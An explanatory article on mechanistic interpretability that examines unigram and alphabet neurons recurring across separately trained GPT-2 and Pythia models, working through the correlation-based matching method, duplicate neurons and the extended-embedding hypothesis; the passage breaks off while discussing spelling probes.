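# Unigram, alphabet and position neurons: simple detectors that recur across language models

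## What a neuron is, and how neurons are matched across models

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers, and each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe, and some never respond at all. Others respond to something simple, such as one word, a first letter, a short run of words, or a position in the text, whatever the text there is. Researchers keep finding these simple neurons when they retrain a model from a different random start, and similar ones appear in other model families.

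Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared copies of GPT-2, a model OpenAI designed in 2019. The copies differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) surveyed the neurons of OPT, a family of models from Meta. Both studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a network compute. Whether separately trained networks end up with the same parts matters to this field because a careful analysis of one model carries over to another only if they do.

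Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several senses in which models can be "the same". For example, every network might carry information about position in the text, while no two networks store it in the same way. They study the narrower question of whether a neuron in one model has a counterpart in another that activates on the same inputs.

### From tokens to neurons

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called the token embedding. GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the context (the text the model processes at once, up to 1,024 tokens for GPT-2).

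The sum of the two embeddings is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position with 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in GPT-2 medium. Each layer updates the residual stream in two steps, each of which computes a result from the stream and adds it back. Attention first moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

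The neurons sit in the feed-forward block, also called the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual-stream vector after a normalization step that standardizes its size, the $\mathbf{W}$s are learned matrices, the $\mathbf{b}$s are learned offsets called biases, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector to a hidden layer four times as wide: 3,072 coordinates in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in GPT-2 medium. One coordinate of that hidden layer is one MLP neuron. For neuron $j$ the activation is

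$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}}^j)$$

and the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is $a_j$ times its output vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$. Interpretability researchers say that a neuron reads from the stream along its input weights and writes to it along its output weights. The input weights determine which inputs activate it, and the output weights determine what difference that makes further on.

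A neuron can detect a single word if its input weights line up with that word's embedding. For a neuron that detects "however", the dot product might be 5 when the current token is "however" and close to 0 for every other token. If the bias is −3, it works as a threshold, and the pre-activation (the number that goes into $\sigma$) is 2 on "however" and about −3 on everything else.

The neuron's output depends on $\sigma$. The OPT models use ReLU, which returns $\max(0, z)$, so the "however" neuron gives 2 on its word and exactly 0 otherwise. GPT-2 uses GeLU, defined as $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With GeLU the same neuron gives about 1.95 on its word and about −0.004 elsewhere. GeLU dips to roughly −0.17 near $z = -0.75$ and moves back towards zero for more negative inputs, so a GPT-2 neuron's output is almost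 never exactly zero. In OPT, one can therefore check whether a neuron ever fired on a test corpus without choosing a cut-off. GPT-2 requires one, and Gurnee and colleagues use zero, counting the fraction of activations above it.

Many current models have a gated MLP. One is Mistral Small 3, for which NVIDIA lists "SwiGLU" gated units. In a gated MLP, each hidden coordinate has two sets of input weights. The network computes the input's dot product with each set, passes one dot product through a smooth nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the other. A neuron in such a model is one hidden coordinate, and its value is this product, which can be large and negative as well as large and positive.

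### Why single neurons have a special status

It is not obvious that single coordinates of the hidden layer deserve special attention, because a direction that combines five hundred of them might be just as meaningful.

If $\sigma$ were the identity function, the MLP would just multiply its input by $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ and add a constant. Inserting any invertible matrix $\mathbf{R}$ and its inverse between the two factors would leave the output unchanged. The hidden coordinates would therefore be an arbitrary choice of axes, and a claim about "neuron 17" would describe that choice rather than the network.

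An elementwise nonlinearity removes that freedom. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations 1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first mix the two values by replacing them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, we get 0 and √2. ReLU leaves these unchanged, so undoing the mixture returns 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The network's behaviour therefore depends on which axes the nonlinearity acts along, and researchers say that the hidden layer has a privileged basis.

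The order of the neurons is still arbitrary, because swapping two neurons together with all their weights doesn't change what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 17 in one training run to correspond to neuron 17 in another, and anyone comparing two runs has to search for each neuron's counterpart.

A privileged basis also doesn't guarantee that interesting features line up with it. Training could spread each feature of the text over hundreds of neurons, differently each time, so that no single neuron would have a good counterpart in another model. Earlier findings, mostly from image networks, are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues cite one study that found very low similarity between networks with different initial weights, and another in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but along different axes. Whether the neuron axes recur has to be tested,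 and the natural control is a random mixture of a layer's neurons, which keeps all the information in the layer and destroys only the axes. If real neurons match across models no better than random mixtures do, single neurons are not the right unit to compare.

### The design of the seed study

Gurnee and colleagues studied five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, labelled a to e, and ran supporting experiments on EleutherAI's Pythia-160M. They fed the models 100 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, in contexts of 512 tokens. They left out padding, beginning-of-sequence and new-line tokens. The GPT-2 copies were trained on a different collection, OpenWebText, so the test text differed somewhat from their training data. The 512-token contexts also cover only the first half of GPT-2's context window.

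For a neuron $i$ in model a and a neuron $j$ in another model $m$, they computed the Pearson correlation of the two activation records over all these tokens:

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i, a_j)}{s_i\, s_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $s_i$ its standard deviation over the test text. The covariance in the numerator is the average, over all tokens, of the product of the two neurons' deviations from their own means. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall together perfectly, whatever their scales, and 0 if they have no linear relation. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, which makes nearly 10 billion pairs for every pair of models. To avoid storing every activation, the team kept running sums as the text streamed through, including one large matrix of pairwise products, and calculated the correlations at the end. (The paper puts the storage it avoided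 at 36 petabytes. At four bytes a number, one GPT-2 medium's activations come to about 39 terabytes, so the unit looks like a slip.)

For the baseline they multiplied the activations of each layer in model $m$ by a random matrix $\mathbf{R}$ with Gaussian entries, which amounts roughly to a random rotation, and searched among the resulting mixed units for the best match to neuron $i$. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average gap between the two searches:

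$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\text{real}_{i,m} - \text{mixed}_{i,m}\right)$$

where $m$ runs over the four comparison models b to e, $\text{real}_{i,m}$ is the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any neuron of model $m$, and $\text{mixed}_{i,m}$ is the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any of that model's mixed units. The subtraction also deals with luck, since the best of 98,304 candidates will correlate with almost anything to some degree. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeds 0.5.

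The search runs only from model a to model b. Neuron $i$ in model a is matched to its best match in model b, even if that neuron's own best match in model a is a different neuron. Several near-identical neurons in model a can therefore have the same match, and each of them counts as universal. The matching rule behind "Rosetta neurons" is stricter and requires each neuron to be the other's best match.

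The strength of the test depends on what the seeds changed. Gurnee and colleagues describe the models as having different random initial weights, and present a change of seed as the smallest possible change. But a seed usually controls more than the initial weights. It can also set the order of the training examples and, in models like these that use dropout, which values training sets to zero at each step.

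Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models trained the GPT-2 copies on OpenWebText for 400,000 steps each, giving each "a different random seed" (Stanford CRFM, 2021). The announcement does not specify which random choices the seed controlled. The team built its code on the training library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The library's data sampler uses the model's seed unless the user sets a separate one, according to documentation quoted in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Set_seed and training argument's data_seed*. The copies therefore probably differed in data order as well as initial weights, but this is an inference from general documentation, and the Stanford team customized the library. If it is right, the matches that Gurnee and colleagues found cannot come from the models having seen the same examples in the same order.

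*PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) released nine additional seeds for each of five Pythia model sizes. EleutherAI also lists versions of Pythia-160M that "decouple" data order from initial weights, which implies that an ordinary Pythia seed sets both. It is unclear whether Gurnee and colleagues compared runs from PolyPythias.

One of the Stanford models may be unusual. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed the same GPT-2 runs through training but left out Arwen, the medium model with seed 21, citing a known issue. Most of Gurnee and colleagues' plots describe this model. The bug report cited is titled "arwen is checkpoint progression outlier?", which concerns the course of training, and it is unclear what that means for the finished network. An unusual model's neurons would presumably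 have fewer counterparts in the other models, so the problem, if there is one, would lower the count of universal neurons.

### How many neurons pass

Few do.

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total | Universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,210 (the paper also gives 1,253) |
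| Pythia-160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

Gurnee and colleagues report that 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal, which is 1.27%, but elsewhere in the same paper they give 1.23%. Both percentages appear in the preprint and in the *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* version. The difference is about forty neurons and affects none of the conclusions.

The threshold of 0.5 matters more, because a lower one would admit more neurons, and the authors say that no principled choice exists. But the ranking of neurons seems fairly stable. Each neuron has a best match in each of the four other models. The gap between the strongest and weakest of these four matches averages 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one model usually has one in all four. The counterpart also tends to be at a similar depth in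 the network.

Gurnee and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 small has so many more universal neurons than the other two models. They suggest that universality may decline as models grow. Size is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Pythia-160M has exactly as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third as many universal ones. The two models differ in training data, dropout and how they handle position. Pythia has no position embedding and instead adds position information in the attention computation. Three models are too few to separate these possible causes, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open until someone trains larger models from several seeds.

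### What sets universal neurons apart

Universal neurons differ statistically from the other neurons in their layers. Gurnee and colleagues ranked each neuron within its layer on a set of measures and found that universal neurons had the same profile in all three models.

Universal neurons tend to have a large negative input bias, so their pre-activations are well below zero on average and they activate on few tokens, much as the "however" neuron does. Their pre-activations also have very high skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and very high kurtosis, which measures how much of its spread comes from rare extreme values. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and non-universal neurons are usually close to those values. A quantity that takes one value on one token in a thousand and a lower value on all the rest has a skew of about 32 and a kurtosis near 1,000. No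 real neuron separates tokens that cleanly, but high skew and kurtosis are what one would expect of a neuron that stays below its threshold except in response to one specific thing.

They also have large weights. Training penalized large weights (a technique called weight decay), so a neuron that keeps them presumably improves the model's predictions enough to offset the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues draw that conclusion, which is reasonable as a tendency but a weak guide to individual neurons. When they examined the neurons with the very largest weights in GPT-2 medium, most responded to the beginning-of-sequence marker and little else.

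Neurons at the other extreme activate on a very large share of tokens. Almost all of them have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they subtract roughly what they respond to from the residual stream. They sit mostly in the first quarter of the network and have low excess correlation. The paper lists this among the results that are not fully understood.

### What a correlation of 0.5 implies

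The profile fits the study's initial guess that universal neurons are more likely to be monosemantic (responsive to one feature of the input) than polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated ones). Gurnee and colleagues based this guess partly on earlier work on small artificial networks, which found that the features with the most effect on the training objective each have a dedicated neuron. The same features should matter in models trained on the same data. They also argue that if neurons pick up unrelated features more or less at random, two models are unlikely to produce the same combination. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million possible pairs, so a neuron that responds to a random pair has roughly a one in 500 chance of having a match among the 98,304 neurons of another GPT-2 medium.

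Partial overlap is much more common than an exact twin, and there the arithmetic of correlation does the sorting. Suppose that each trigger is a rare token with frequency $p$, and that a neuron has activation 1 on its triggers and 0 elsewhere. Neuron A has $k$ triggers. Neuron B, in another model, also has $k$ triggers, and the two share exactly one. Each neuron is active on a fraction $kp$ of tokens, so its variance is $kp - k^2p^2$. Both are active together on a fraction $p$, so their covariance is $p - k^2p^2$. The correlation is

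$$\rho = \frac{p - k^2p^2}{kp - k^2p^2} \approx \frac{1}{k}$$

because the terms in $p^2$ are negligible when the tokens are rare. Two neurons with five triggers each and one in common correlate at only 0.2. Even with two triggers each they reach just 0.5, and fall below the bar once the baseline comes off.

Now replace A by a pure detector for the shared token. Its variance is about $p$, the covariance is still about $p$, and

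$$\rho \approx \frac{p}{\sqrt{p \cdot kp}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This is less strict. Two pure detectors for the same token correlate at 1. A pure detector correlates at 0.71 with a neuron that has two triggers, 0.58 with one that has three, and exactly 0.5 with one that has four.

Subtracting the baseline only slightly lowers the scores of neurons like these. A mixed unit in GPT-2 medium is a random weighted sum of 4,096 neurons. If those neurons were uncorrelated and equally variable, a mixed unit's correlation with any one of them would typically be about 1/64, and the best of 4,096 mixed units would reach only about 0.06. Real neurons are correlated, so real baselines are higher, especially for a neuron whose activity rises and falls with that of many others in its layer. Subtracting the baseline lowers such a neuron's score more than a rare-token detector's. The measure therefore favours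 sparse, specific neurons to some extent by construction, which may explain part of the statistical profile of universal neurons.

In practice, a neuron's triggers are not equal, and this changes the result. Each trigger counts in proportion to its frequency times the square of the activation it produces. If neuron B has an activation of 3 on the shared token and 1 on three other equally common tokens, it correlates with the pure detector at $3/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.87. Two such neurons with the same strong trigger and different weak ones correlate at 0.75 and would easily pass as universal. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility for the near-duplicate neurons they found within a single model, which may respond alike to a common feature while each also responds to its own set of rarer ones. When they compared the weights of such neurons directly, very few were literal copies, which they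 take as some support for that explanation.

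## Unigram neurons in GPT-2: one neuron, one word

Among the neurons that recur across seeds, the most common type responds to one particular token (a word or word piece) and, at least approximately, to nothing else. Gurnee and colleagues call these unigram neurons, after the linguists' word for a single item of text. The imagined "however" neuron would be one. Most of the real ones are in the first two layers. They closely resemble the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT using a different rule.

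### How the test labels a neuron

Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test starts with a yes-or-no label for every token in the text, such as "is this token 'however'?" or "does it contain a digit?". Some labels come from the vocabulary and others from spaCy, a software package that tags words with their grammatical roles. The test then measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation goes with the label:

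$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of the neuron's activations, $y$ is the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the label 1, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The numerator is the variance that remains within the two groups. If the label accounts for all the variation in the neuron's activations, the numerator is 0 and the score is 1. If the neuron's average activation is the same in both groups, the score is 0. In the published version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues note that regression trees, a standard prediction method, use the same quantity to choose their splits.

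Suppose that a text has ten tokens and two of them are "however". The neuron's activation is 2 on the first "however", 1 on the second and 0 on everything else, so the overall variance is 0.41. The label "however" puts 2 and 1 in one group, with variance 0.25, and the eight zeros in the other, with variance 0. Since $\beta$ is 0.2, the remaining variance is 0.05 and the score is 1 − 0.05/0.41, or 0.88. The label "begins with h" also covers a "his" and a "here", so its yes group is 2, 1, 0, 0, with variance 0.69. The remaining variance is then 0.275 and the score is only 0.33, so "however" describes this neuron better.

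For a yes-or-no label, this score equals the square of the correlation between activation and label, so it doesn't show whether the neuron's activation rises or falls on the word. The score also depends on how common the word is. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on its word, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the word makes up one token in a hundred, the neuron scores 0.76. If it makes up one in a thousand, the same neuron scores 0.28, because small fluctuations on the other 999 tokens now account for most of the variance. A low score can therefore mean that the word is rare rather than that the neuron is unselective. Gurnee and colleagues give neither a cut-off for the score nor a count of unigram neurons, so "most common" is their qualitative judgement.

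### How one neuron can pick out one token

In a simple model, a single neuron can easily separate one token from the 50,256 others. Suppose the neuron's input is just the embedding of the current token, and the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. Let the neuron's input weights be 6 times the embedding of "however". The dot product of the weights and the input is then 6 for "however". For any other token, it is 6 times the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between that token's embedding and the embedding of "however".

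Random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarities average 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036, and the largest among 50,256 tokens is about 0.15. With a bias of −3, which cancels half the response to the target, the pre-activation is 3 on "however", about −3 on a typical token and about −2.1 on the most similar other token. After GeLU these become 3.0, −0.004 and −0.04. Another token would need a cosine similarity above 0.5, nearly fourteen standard deviations from the average, to make the pre-activation positive.

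In this model, any token could have its own detector, but the number of neurons limits how many tokens can. The first two layers of GPT-2 small contain 6,144 neurons, about one for every eight tokens in the vocabulary.

In real embeddings, unlike random ones, related tokens lie close together. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found an average cosine similarity of 0.520 between pairs of tokens in GPT-2 small that differ by a capital letter, a preceding space or a plural ending, or that share a root. The pairs came from cases in which one part of the model had treated a word's relative much like the word itself, so they may be closer than related tokens usually are. At a similarity of 0.52, a relative of "however" would be past the threshold, with a pre-activation of about 0.12.

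A bias of −4.5 would still let the neuron exclude the relative, but it would also halve the pre-activation on "however". Making the input weights perpendicular to the relative's embedding reduces the response to "however" less. If the weights keep the same length, their dot product with "however" falls only to $\sqrt{1-0.52^2}$, or 85%, of its original value. With three relatives, each having a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the target and with one another, it falls to 78%.

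The input is also more than an embedding. For a first-layer neuron it is

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{E}_t + \mathbf{P}_i + \mathbf{A})$$

where $\mathbf{E}_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $\mathbf{P}_i$ that of position $i$, as in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), and $\mathbf{A}$ is what the first attention step has brought in from earlier tokens. Because layer normalization holds the whole sum to a standard size, a long vector from attention shrinks the token's share of it, and the "however" neuron responds less strongly although the word hasn't changed.

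This probably matters most for words like "of" and "the". McDougall and colleagues report that such function words have shorter output vectors than the average token in GPT-2 small, and because the model uses the same vectors for input, their embeddings are short too. Position and context would then make up more of the neuron's input. Training can partly compensate by turning the input weights away from the directions in which position and context vary, but these influences are still a good reason to include the word "approximately" in the definition.

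### Several tokens for one word

GPT-2's tokenizer makes a preceding space part of the token, so a common word such as "on" often has four tokens ("on", "On", " on" and " On"). Their ID numbers don't indicate that they belong together. Later tokenizers have the same property. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) merged such variants in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, mainly by ignoring capitals and differences in formatting, which reduced the number of distinct entries by 23%.

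Gurnee and colleagues broke down the activations of neurons that respond to alphabetical strings by whether the string was a standalone word, the first piece of a longer word, or a later piece. For "an", examples are the article itself, "anagram" (split into "an" and "agram") and "Gigantism" (split into "Gig", "an" and "tism"). Several neurons in one model often respond to the same string, and some of them differ in how strongly they respond to each use.

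A neuron can't detect all of these differences directly. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes the "an" of "anagram" it has not yet reached "agram". The neuron's input would be identical if the next word were "apple" and the token and earlier text were the same. The neuron can respond differently to standalone words and word beginnings only if the two groups contain different variants of the token or follow different kinds of text. A piece from the middle of a word is easier to distinguish because it has no preceding space and is usually a different token.

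### The "extended" embedding

It is odd that unigram neurons exist. An ideal unigram neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream whenever its token appears, equal to its activation $a$ times its output vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, and adds almost nothing on all other tokens. The model could get nearly the same effect without the neuron by changing the token's embedding from $\mathbf{E}_t$ to $\mathbf{E}_t + a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$.

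Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embedding may not hold all the relevant information about a token, and that the model uses neurons to build a higher-capacity "extended" embedding. They base this on the neurons that treat variants of a word differently.

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 coordinates both before and after the first MLP, so a token's extended embedding has no more dimensions than the original, and "capacity" can't mean that here. A better reason why the original embedding might fall short is that GPT-2 uses the same vector to represent "however" on input and to score "however" as the next token. This arrangement is called tied embeddings. *onóna* (2026), which proposes loosening it, describes how training adjusts each vector for both roles at once.

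The two roles can conflict. A model with tied embeddings and no layers would score token B after token A as $\mathbf{E}_A \cdot \mathbf{E}_B$, which is also its score for A after B. "Kong" follows "Hong" far more often than the reverse, but this model would have to give both orders the same score. A neuron has separate input and output weights, so it can respond to "Hong" and write in the direction of "Kong".

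If tied embeddings are the main reason for unigram neurons, models with untied embeddings should have fewer such neurons. The Pythia models, which keep separate input and output vectors, would be a natural comparison, but Gurnee and colleagues show unigram neurons only for GPT-2 medium. A second possible reason would also apply to untied models. The first attention step reads the embedding before any neuron has acted, and some information about a token may be more useful to later layers than to that step. Neurons let the model add that information afterwards.

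There is fairly strong evidence that GPT-2 small's first MLP produces a new version of the embedding. McDougall and colleagues subtracted the original token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, then ran the rest of the model. On 3,000 documents, the average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers therefore don't need the original embedding as long as they have what the first layer added. The original embedding may even make predictions worse, since the embedding and unembedding vectors are tied, which pushes the model towards repeating the current token.

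Studies of particular tasks also found the first MLP important. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people and then have one give something to the other, so that the last word should be the recipient's name. When they removed the first MLP, the model preferred the wrong name. Removing any other single MLP made little difference. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found the first MLP highly important for continuing sequences such as "1 2 3", and suggests that it may act as a "further embedding".

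All of this evidence, though, concerns a whole layer of 3,072 neurons, not just its unigram neurons. Neurons that each respond to many tokens could together build a new embedding, much as the columns of an ordinary embedding table do. GPT-2 medium has only about 1,250 universal neurons of all kinds. Even if each were a unigram neuron for a different token, they would cover 2.5% of the vocabulary. The universal unigram neurons can therefore extend the embeddings of at most a small set of tokens, and other neurons have to handle the rest.

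More recent designs give a model extra token-specific storage. In a gated MLP, *STEM* (2026) replaces one of the two sets of dot products with a table that has a row for each token, and reports better performance. Performance fell when the table replaced the other set, which adjusts the output to the context. Cheng and colleagues added tables for short token sequences to some layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. It outscored a model of equal size and compute by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. According to their analysis, the early layers no longer have to reconstruct fixed patterns when the tables are present. These results suggest that an ordinary embedding table leaves out useful token-level information, which makes the extended-embedding hypothesis more plausible. But neither study tested whether GPT-2's unigram neurons supply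 that information.

### Near-duplicate neurons

The hypothesis explains why a token might have a neuron, but not why some tokens have several in the same model. If two neurons in one layer have the same input weights and bias, they always have the same activation $a$. Their combined contribution is $a\mathbf{u}_1 + a\mathbf{u}_2 = a(\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{u}_2)$, where $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ are their output vectors. One neuron with the output vector $\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{u}_2$ would make the same contribution and free the other for something else.

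The most extreme case that Gurnee and colleagues mention is a group of 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker at the start of the text. It isn't clear how these neurons came to count as universal, because the team left that token out when it computed the correlations. The neurons would have to match across models in their small fluctuations on other tokens, which is possible because a correlation ignores scale. If the marker always comes first, it is also hard to tell whether the neurons respond to the marker or to the first position.

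To see how alike such neurons are, Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron with the others in its model to find the closest match by cosine similarity, once using input weights and once using output weights. Very few neurons had an exact copy. Universal neurons were much more similar to their closest matches than other neurons were, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that duplication may be a small effect in the network as a whole. GPT-2 small had more duplication than GPT-2 medium or Pythia-160M.

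They list five possible explanations.

Weight decay seems unlikely to explain the duplicate neurons. It penalizes the square of each weight, so splitting an output vector equally between two neurons halves the penalty on the output weights. But the second neuron also needs input weights, which add to the penalty, and for a ReLU neuron the two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose two neurons replace one whose input and output weights are equally large, and each has both sets of weights and the input bias divided by √2. Each new neuron then contributes half the original output, and the total penalty is unchanged. GeLU is close to ReLU for large activations, so GPT-2 should also gain little from splitting. If weight decay did cause the duplication, the two neurons should have equal output vectors, since that would minimize the penalty, but the weight comparison found very few copies of that kind.

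**Dropout** seems unlikely to explain the duplicate neurons. These GPT-2 models use a dropout probability of 0.1, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that dropout acts on the output of the MLP, after the model has summed the contributions of all the neurons. Dropping a coordinate of that sum removes every neuron's contribution to it, so a duplicate doesn't help. A duplicate would help if dropout acted on neuron activations, because the model would lose both signals only one time in a hundred, compared with one time in ten for a single neuron. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same dropout rate but differ in how much redundancy they show, which doesn't suggest a role for dropout either.

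The duplicates may be leftovers that were useful earlier in training and then got stuck. Universal neurons keep large weights despite weight decay, which is some evidence against this. Similarity between the finished weights can't settle the question, but following the duplicates through saved training checkpoints would be a more direct test.

The neurons may share a common trigger but differ in their rarer triggers. Their input weights should then be similar but not identical. For example, if each neuron's weights combine the shared direction at strength 3 with three directions of its own at strength 1, and all the directions are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between two neurons' weights is 9/12, or 0.75. This fits the finding that there are closely similar neurons but few copies.

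**Ensembling.** Several neurons may compute the same feature, each with some independent error, so the errors partly cancel when summed. With $n$ such neurons, the variance of the average error is $1/n$ of the variance for one neuron. This explanation also predicts that the neurons' weights are similar but not identical.

Gurnee and colleagues think their comparison supports the last two explanations, rare features and ensembling. That seems right, but the comparison does little to distinguish between them. Suppose that a "however" neuron also responds weakly to a rare surname. On the rare-features account, the neuron also serves to detect the surname, while on the ensembling account, the response is an error that the other "however" neurons dilute. One way to find out, which Gurnee and colleagues don't report trying, would be to silence the neuron only where the surname occurs and check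 whether the predictions get worse.

Ensembling is also a weaker explanation for unigram neurons than for some neurons in late layers. Gurnee and colleagues found many late neurons that raise or lower the score of the same set of next tokens, such as years. Averaging several estimates makes sense there because it is uncertain whether the next token is a year. The current token is already known, so a unigram neuron can make errors only because of context, position and similar tokens. Some apparent duplicates may simply respond differently to the variants of a word, and so detect slightly different things.

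A newer and much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, provides better evidence that models do spread a job over several neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched it for groups of neurons that matter to the same predictions. One group has six neurons, in six different layers. After the article "an", it makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel. The group passed their tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an" as an article rather than as a piece of a word.

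They measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities for the next token don't change. On prompts that end in "an", removing all six gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. They then switched off the other neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are influential on a large share of prompts, and removed members of the group in different combinations:

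| Members removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. This resembles ensembling more than a set of leftover neurons, because the members clearly matter once several are gone. But they selected these neurons for their joint effect on predictions, not for similar input weights, and a later neuron may depend on what an earlier one has written to the residual stream. Not every group is this redundant. In another group from the same model, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

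## Alphabet neurons: responses to a first letter

Some unigram neurons in GPT-2 respond to a single-letter token, such as "s", and less strongly to longer tokens that begin with the same letter, such as "short" and "stocks". Gurnee and colleagues call these alphabet neurons. They are surprising because GPT-2 receives token numbers rather than letters, and nothing in the number for "short" indicates that the word begins with an s.

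### The two-level response

In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found alphabet neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 for 18 of the 26 English letters. Some letters have several near-duplicate neurons. The model may still have neurons for the other eight letters, because the threshold would exclude a neuron that scored 0.45 or one whose function is spread over several neurons in the other copies of the model.

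A single dot product can produce both levels of response. An example is the simple model of the "however" neuron with its input weights changed to 6 times the embedding of "s" and its bias changed from −3 to −1. If the embedding of "short" has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that of "s", the pre-activation is 5 on "s", 0.8 on "short" and −1 on an unrelated token. After GeLU, these become about 5.0, 0.6 and −0.16. These numbers are invented, but any such neuron works only if the embeddings of tokens that begin with s resemble the embedding of "s" more than other tokens' embeddings do, at least along the direction of the neuron's input weights.

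When neurons are matched across models, the weaker response can affect the correlation more than the stronger one, because words that begin with a letter are far more common than the letter on its own. Suppose the single letter makes up one token in 2,000 and gives an activation of 3, while longer tokens that begin with it make up 7% of the text and give 0.5. This neuron would correlate at only 0.46 with a pure detector for the single letter, but at 0.88 with a neuron that responds only to the longer tokens. So it could pass the threshold only if its counterparts also responded to the first letter of longer tokens. If its weaker response were less than about a twelfth of the stronger one, the single letter would affect the correlation more. The excess correlation combines both responses, so it doesn't show which one recurs more reliably.

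### What an embedding contains about spelling

Researchers usually test whether an embedding contains information about letters by training a probe, a small classifier whose only input is the embedding. In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained one probe per letter to decide whether a token contains that letter. Half of each probe's examples contained the letter. They kept forms of the same word, such as "stock" and "stocks", on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a related form it had seen in training. Probes trained on random embeddings scored about 50, which is chance.

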